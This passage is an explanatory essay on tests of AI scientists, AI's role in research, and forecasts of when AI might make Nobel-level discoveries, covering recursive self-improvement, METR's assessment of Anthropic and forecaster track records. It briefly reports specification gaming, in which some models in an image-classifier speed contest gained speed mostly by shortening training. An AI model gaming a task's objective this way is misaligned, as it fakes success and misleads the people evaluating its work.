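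Yin would take success in most of the seven tests as a sign that AI was on the right path, and compares such success to beating a top Go player of a thousand years ago. The list leaves out biology and chemistry, the subjects Kitano cares about most, because discoveries in them need either physical experiments or background knowledge so broad that it might give the answer away.

The ban on human knowledge also rules out every current language model. Models trained only on old texts, such as those ending in 1913 or before 1900, are a compromise, but it is hard to keep later writing out of their training data. A scan of a book from 1890 may include an introduction from 1990, and a few sentences about relativity could be enough to invalidate the test.

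Even with perfectly clean texts, hindsight would still be a problem, because the examiners know which facts turned out to matter. GPT-1900's developer chose the photoelectric effect for it to explain, whereas a physicist in 1899 had to find that effect among hundreds of odd results, most of which led nowhere. Yin's planetary test has a similar fault. Its software calculates positions from modern astronomy, so the data contain none of the errors Kepler had to deal with.

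A simulated world may not contain the physical law that an AI is being tested on. Yin suggests placing a stone block in the air in Minecraft and seeing where it is a second later, but stone blocks do not fall in the game.

Hindsight also biases tests towards theories that turned out to be right. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularity. A program that always proposed a hidden planet would pass a test based on Neptune, so a fair test also needs cases like Mercury and cases with nothing to discover.

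### Choosing a question and judging the result

In most of these tests, people chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) presents a system that chooses its own question and carries it through to a revised paper without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated its five papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. No human reviewers checked these ratings. The choice of question was not entirely the system's own, because during development the kind of research it produced changed with the one or two sentences that people had written to set the area.

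Agents also stay close to existing ideas when the goal is fixed. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to speed up language model training. It found a large gap between models at every stage, including choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. No agent came up with a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

AI shows more promise at judging results. In a later issue of the newsletter, Clark describes a test in which an agent has to measure how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets one set of measurements, four more experiments to design, and a simulator, but it isn't told that the simulator may be wrong. For instance, the real sample might have a glued joint or lose heat through its sides. An agent that trusts the simulator will report a precise but wrong answer. When the simulator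 left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting.

The A-Lab failed at a similar task when it mistook known materials for new ones, and the Opus agents failed at one in the summer of 2026. This task is also much smaller, because the agent already knows what to measure and will not learn whether the measurement was worth making.

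The improvement from one generation of models to the next can be large. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable could improve the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not and gained most of their speed by shortening the training.

In 15 months, agents went from failing most reproductions of published work to completing nearly all of them. They still judge their own results unreliably, but on well-defined experiments the newest models are clearly better than those from earlier in the year. A comparable gain in choosing research questions is much harder to find, perhaps partly because nobody has a good way to score it. Reviewers can tell within a week whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data, but it can take years to tell whether a question was worth asking.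 Yamanaka's own team needed years to learn what the Fbx15 mice were useful for.

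## Forecasts of when AI will match the best scientists

Forecasts of when AI will match the best scientists range from 2027 to the 2070s. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they are forecasting different things: a single discovery, a general ability, or the automation of nearly every job.

### The dates and what they refer to

Two of the best-known forecasts come from people who build AI scientists. One is from Sam Rodriques, chief executive of FutureHouse, which developed Robin. He told Scientific American that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize "by 2030 at the latest". Rodriques expects AI in science to first assist with particular tasks, then develop and evaluate its own hypotheses from papers and data, and finally ask its own questions and run its own experiments. His forecast seems to be about the last stage,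 which would make it a forecast about reading 2, a discovery without human direction.

In the same article, from October 2025, King called it "almost certain" that AI would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and said the question was whether this would take "50 years or 10". That means between 2035 and 2075, and most of that range falls after the Challenge's deadline. By August 2026 King wrote that progress was "ahead of schedule", which suggests the earlier end of the range. Both men know the technology well, and would find it easier to raise money if funders thought the goal was close.

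*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger survey by Anthropic, in which 91 per cent of the company's responding staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, Anthropic asked respondents when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The wording doesn't require AI to choose the problem itself, so respondents who expected such a discovery could have had either reading 1 or reading 2 in mind.

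The 1,334 responding employees build and use the most advanced models every day, but their employer profits if they are right. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about how quickly it will improve.

The public's figure of 39 per cent excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 per cent of respondents, depending on the question. Including them would lower it to between 31 and 34 per cent. When pollsters repeated the survey in the second half of September, soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the 39 per cent had risen to 44, the largest change in any answer.

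The most careful forecast is of when AI will outperform most professionals, rather than the best scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expect anyone to be able to buy such a system. It would have to outperform 90 per cent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

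This milestone is broader than Kitano's, because a machine that had found the cause of Alzheimer's disease would fail the test if it was a poor tax lawyer. It is also lower, since one scientist in ten could still be better than the machine. And the dates assume that the milestone will arrive before 2100, to which the median expert gave a probability of only 80 per cent. Combining the experts' median answers gives a rough forecast without that assumption:

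| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |

On these figures, the experts thought the chance of such a system by the end of 2050 was slightly less than even. However, they were predicting when most of the panel would agree that it existed, which could be some time after it first existed. They also answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

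Those results helped change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less productive as a result.

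Patel also brought together the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They discussed an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Erdil gave a probability of about 20 per cent that one would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo's figure was above 50 per cent. Here are all the forecasts together:

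| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriques | October 2025 | A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | By 2030 |
| King | October 2025 | AI good enough to win Nobel Prizes | 2035 to 2075 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |
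| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% say by 2030 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

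Differences in definition cannot explain the whole spread of forecasts, because Patel and Kokotajlo chose the most demanding milestones in the table yet gave some of the earliest dates. Their dates are early because they expect AI to speed up its own development.

### How AI could speed up AI research

AI research happens mostly on computers, and much of it produces a score, such as a model's result on a test. In these ways it resembles mathematics, where AI has improved quickly. Once a system is as good as the best human researchers, a company can run thousands of copies of it to work on a better one. Patel expects this to produce so much progress in a single year that AI would catch up with experts in other fields soon afterwards.

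Whether the process runs away depends on two numbers. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and even an endless series would finish within 24 months. But each generation may be harder to develop than the last. If it needs 1.5 times as much work, the series takes 48 months. If it needs twice as much, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every generation takes 12 months. In general, if the first generation takes a time T, each generation multiplies the speed of research by s, and the work required grows by a factor w, the whole series takes

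T / (1 − w/s)

as long as w is smaller than s. If w is larger, progress slows down. The record of human research gives some reason to expect a high w, since keeping up Moore's Law has taken ever more researchers. Charles Jones worked on that finding and is also one of the economists behind Anthropic's survey. And no real series is endless, because each generation needs chips and electricity that somebody has to supply.

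The other difficulty is that AI may speed up only some of the work. If a proportion p of the time goes on tasks that AI makes k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Suppose programmers spend 30 per cent of a project writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project goes only about 1.4 times faster, because people still have to decide what to build and wait for training runs. If AI could do 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the project would go more than five times faster.

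In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts and ten superforecasters, partly because people disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability implied (METR, 2025). Since then, two of the leading AI companies have provided evidence from their own laboratories that supports different conclusions.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

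METR spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. METR had access to internal data that no outsider had seen, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check the estimate.

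Google DeepMind had reported the month before that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and to investment in how it organised its work.

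Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later appeared to contradict the report in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or he may have been describing help that was too small to affect the index. An interview remark is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

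METR's estimate deserves more weight than either of DeepMind's statements, because METR is independent of the company it assessed. But it does not refute DeepMind's report. The two companies may differ in how much of their research AI can do, and the formula for partial speed-ups shows that a laboratory could have AI do most of its programming and still speed up its research very little.

If a doubling of the pace lasted, and the panel's experts had assumed the older pace, the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 would shrink to 12 and their median would move to 2038, close to Erdil's date for full automation. But some of them had surely allowed for faster progress already. METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, and in the tests on whole projects, agents were weakest where the task was not well specified. In Epoch AI's test, neither of the models that had not seen the human method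 could invent one as good, and the feedback loop depends on that kind of invention.

### What better software cannot speed up

An AI system that reasoned better than any biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a prediction by Amodei that amounts to a tenfold speed-up of progress in biology. Even infinitely fast AI could achieve that only if the steps it cannot shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time today. Those steps take up far more than a tenth of the time in drug development, where clinical trials take most of a decade.

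Money is another limit. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, gave Goldman the example of a scientist who wants to do 100 experiments but can pay for only ten.

Cool's example also illustrates the best reply, which is that good judgement can remove steps from a list the formula treats as fixed. If only one of the 100 experiments would lead to a discovery, a scientist who picks ten at random has a 10 per cent chance of including it. If AI could rank the experiments well enough to put the right one in the top ten half the time, the same money would produce five times as many discoveries, even if no experiment went faster.

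Some discoveries also start from research that others have already funded. In 1986 Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by comparing two sets of papers that no publication had directly linked. King uses this as an early example of finding hypotheses in the literature. Researchers still have to test such a hypothesis on patients, but searching for it costs very little.

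How much the physical limits matter therefore depends on the subject and the date. Rodriques thought the most promising areas were materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Other laboratories could confirm a room-temperature superconductor within weeks. A treatment for Alzheimer's that AI proposed tomorrow would probably still be in trials in 2030, though an explanation of the disease might be accepted sooner. The limits matter much less for forecasts about 2050, because 24 years is long enough to take two drugs from first idea to approval, one after the other.

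Robots may relax some of the limits, but they are further behind than AI software. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online shop Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts about AI have a poor record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging, and that experts' predictions were not visibly better than non-experts'. One of its examples is a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

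They also compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field, with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from outside. The Dartmouth scientists' predictions turned out to be very inaccurate and Dreyfus was right about a great deal, even though anyone choosing between them at the time should have trusted the scientists, who knew the subject and had a plan. People who make such long-range forecasts get little practice, because someone who names a date 30 years away may never find out how wrong it was.

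Those early forecasts mostly expected too much progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent predictions in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that they tended to expect too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

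The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the standard of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had made a better forecast, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight.

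Bolder forecasters have been more accurate. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. They were assessing their own work, and Todd's figure of 70 to 90 per cent comes from the same group, though Todd also calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

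The record of past forecasts doesn't justify moving all of today's forecasts earlier. Todd scored predictions about test results, programming, mathematics and revenue, none of which depend on a laboratory experiment. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have much effect on economic growth or employment by now, although those effects depend on far more than the ability of the models. The recent errors are a good reason to expect faster progress on anything a computer can check, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon AI will explain a disease.

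A more cautious way to correct Rodriques's forecast of about five years is to apply Todd's rule for company leaders, which multiplies the time by one to three. That gives a date between 2030 and 2040. This is only a rough guide, because the rule is based on much shorter forecasts by the leaders of larger companies.

### From a discovery to a prize

Almost all these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but Kitano's challenge, as he worded it in 2021, was for AI to win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Nobel Prizes are usually awarded years after the discoveries they honor. If the delay is 20 years, AI has to make its discovery by 2030, and if it is 30 years, the deadline passed in 2020.

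Shoba (2026) says in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that the work honoured this year had waited two to four decades. That is right for medicine and chemistry, but the physics prize went to Francis Halzen for the IceCube observatory at the South Pole, which first detected high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system only 13 years earlier, in 2013. However, the official citation in Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Nobel Prizes Honor Pioneering Scientific Achievements* (2026) also credits Halzen's contributions to the observatory itself, which began much earlier.

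The last column shows how late a discovery could come and still win a prize by 2050, if it waited as long as each of these did:

| Discovery | Year | Prize | Wait in years | Latest date for a prize by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan's non-linear effects in chemical reactions | 1986 | 2026 | 40 | 2010 |
| Soai's self-reinforcing reaction | 1995 | 2026 | 31 | 2019 |
| The light-sensitive protein behind optogenetics | 2003 | 2026 | 23 | 2027 |
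| IceCube's neutrinos | 2013 | 2026 | 13 | 2037 |
| CRISPR as a programmable tool | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | 2042 |
| Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells | 2006 | 2012 | 6 | 2044 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | 2046 |

AlphaFold 2 proved its worth quickly because a blind contest confirmed its accuracy at once and biologists soon put its predictions to use. Optogenetics took longer. Georg Nagel and Peter Hegemann showed in 2003 that a protein from a green alga could make human cells respond to light, but Karl Deisseroth still had to turn the protein into a switch for nerve cells, and neuroscientists then had to find out what they could learn with it.

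A discovery by AI could win recognition quickly if, like AlphaFold 2, it produced a result that anyone could test and use immediately. A new theory of how memory works would probably take much longer to win recognition, whether a human or an AI proposed it.

The waits in the table are short for recent discoveries because only those that won a prize quickly can be included so far. A 2015 discovery that takes 20 years to win will not appear until 2035, so the short waits do not show that the Nobel committees are getting faster.

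The rules add a further delay of unknown length, because a machine cannot receive the prize. The committees might honour the people who built or directed it, as they did with AlphaFold, or wait while scientists argued over who deserved the credit. Neither would affect when the discovery was made.

The date of a discovery and the date of a prize therefore need separate forecasts. Both dates depend on AI, experiments and money, but the prize date also depends on how quickly other scientists come to rely on the result and on the Nobel committee's choice. If Rodriques is right and AI makes its discovery in 2030, a wait as long as the one for optogenetics would put the prize in 2053.
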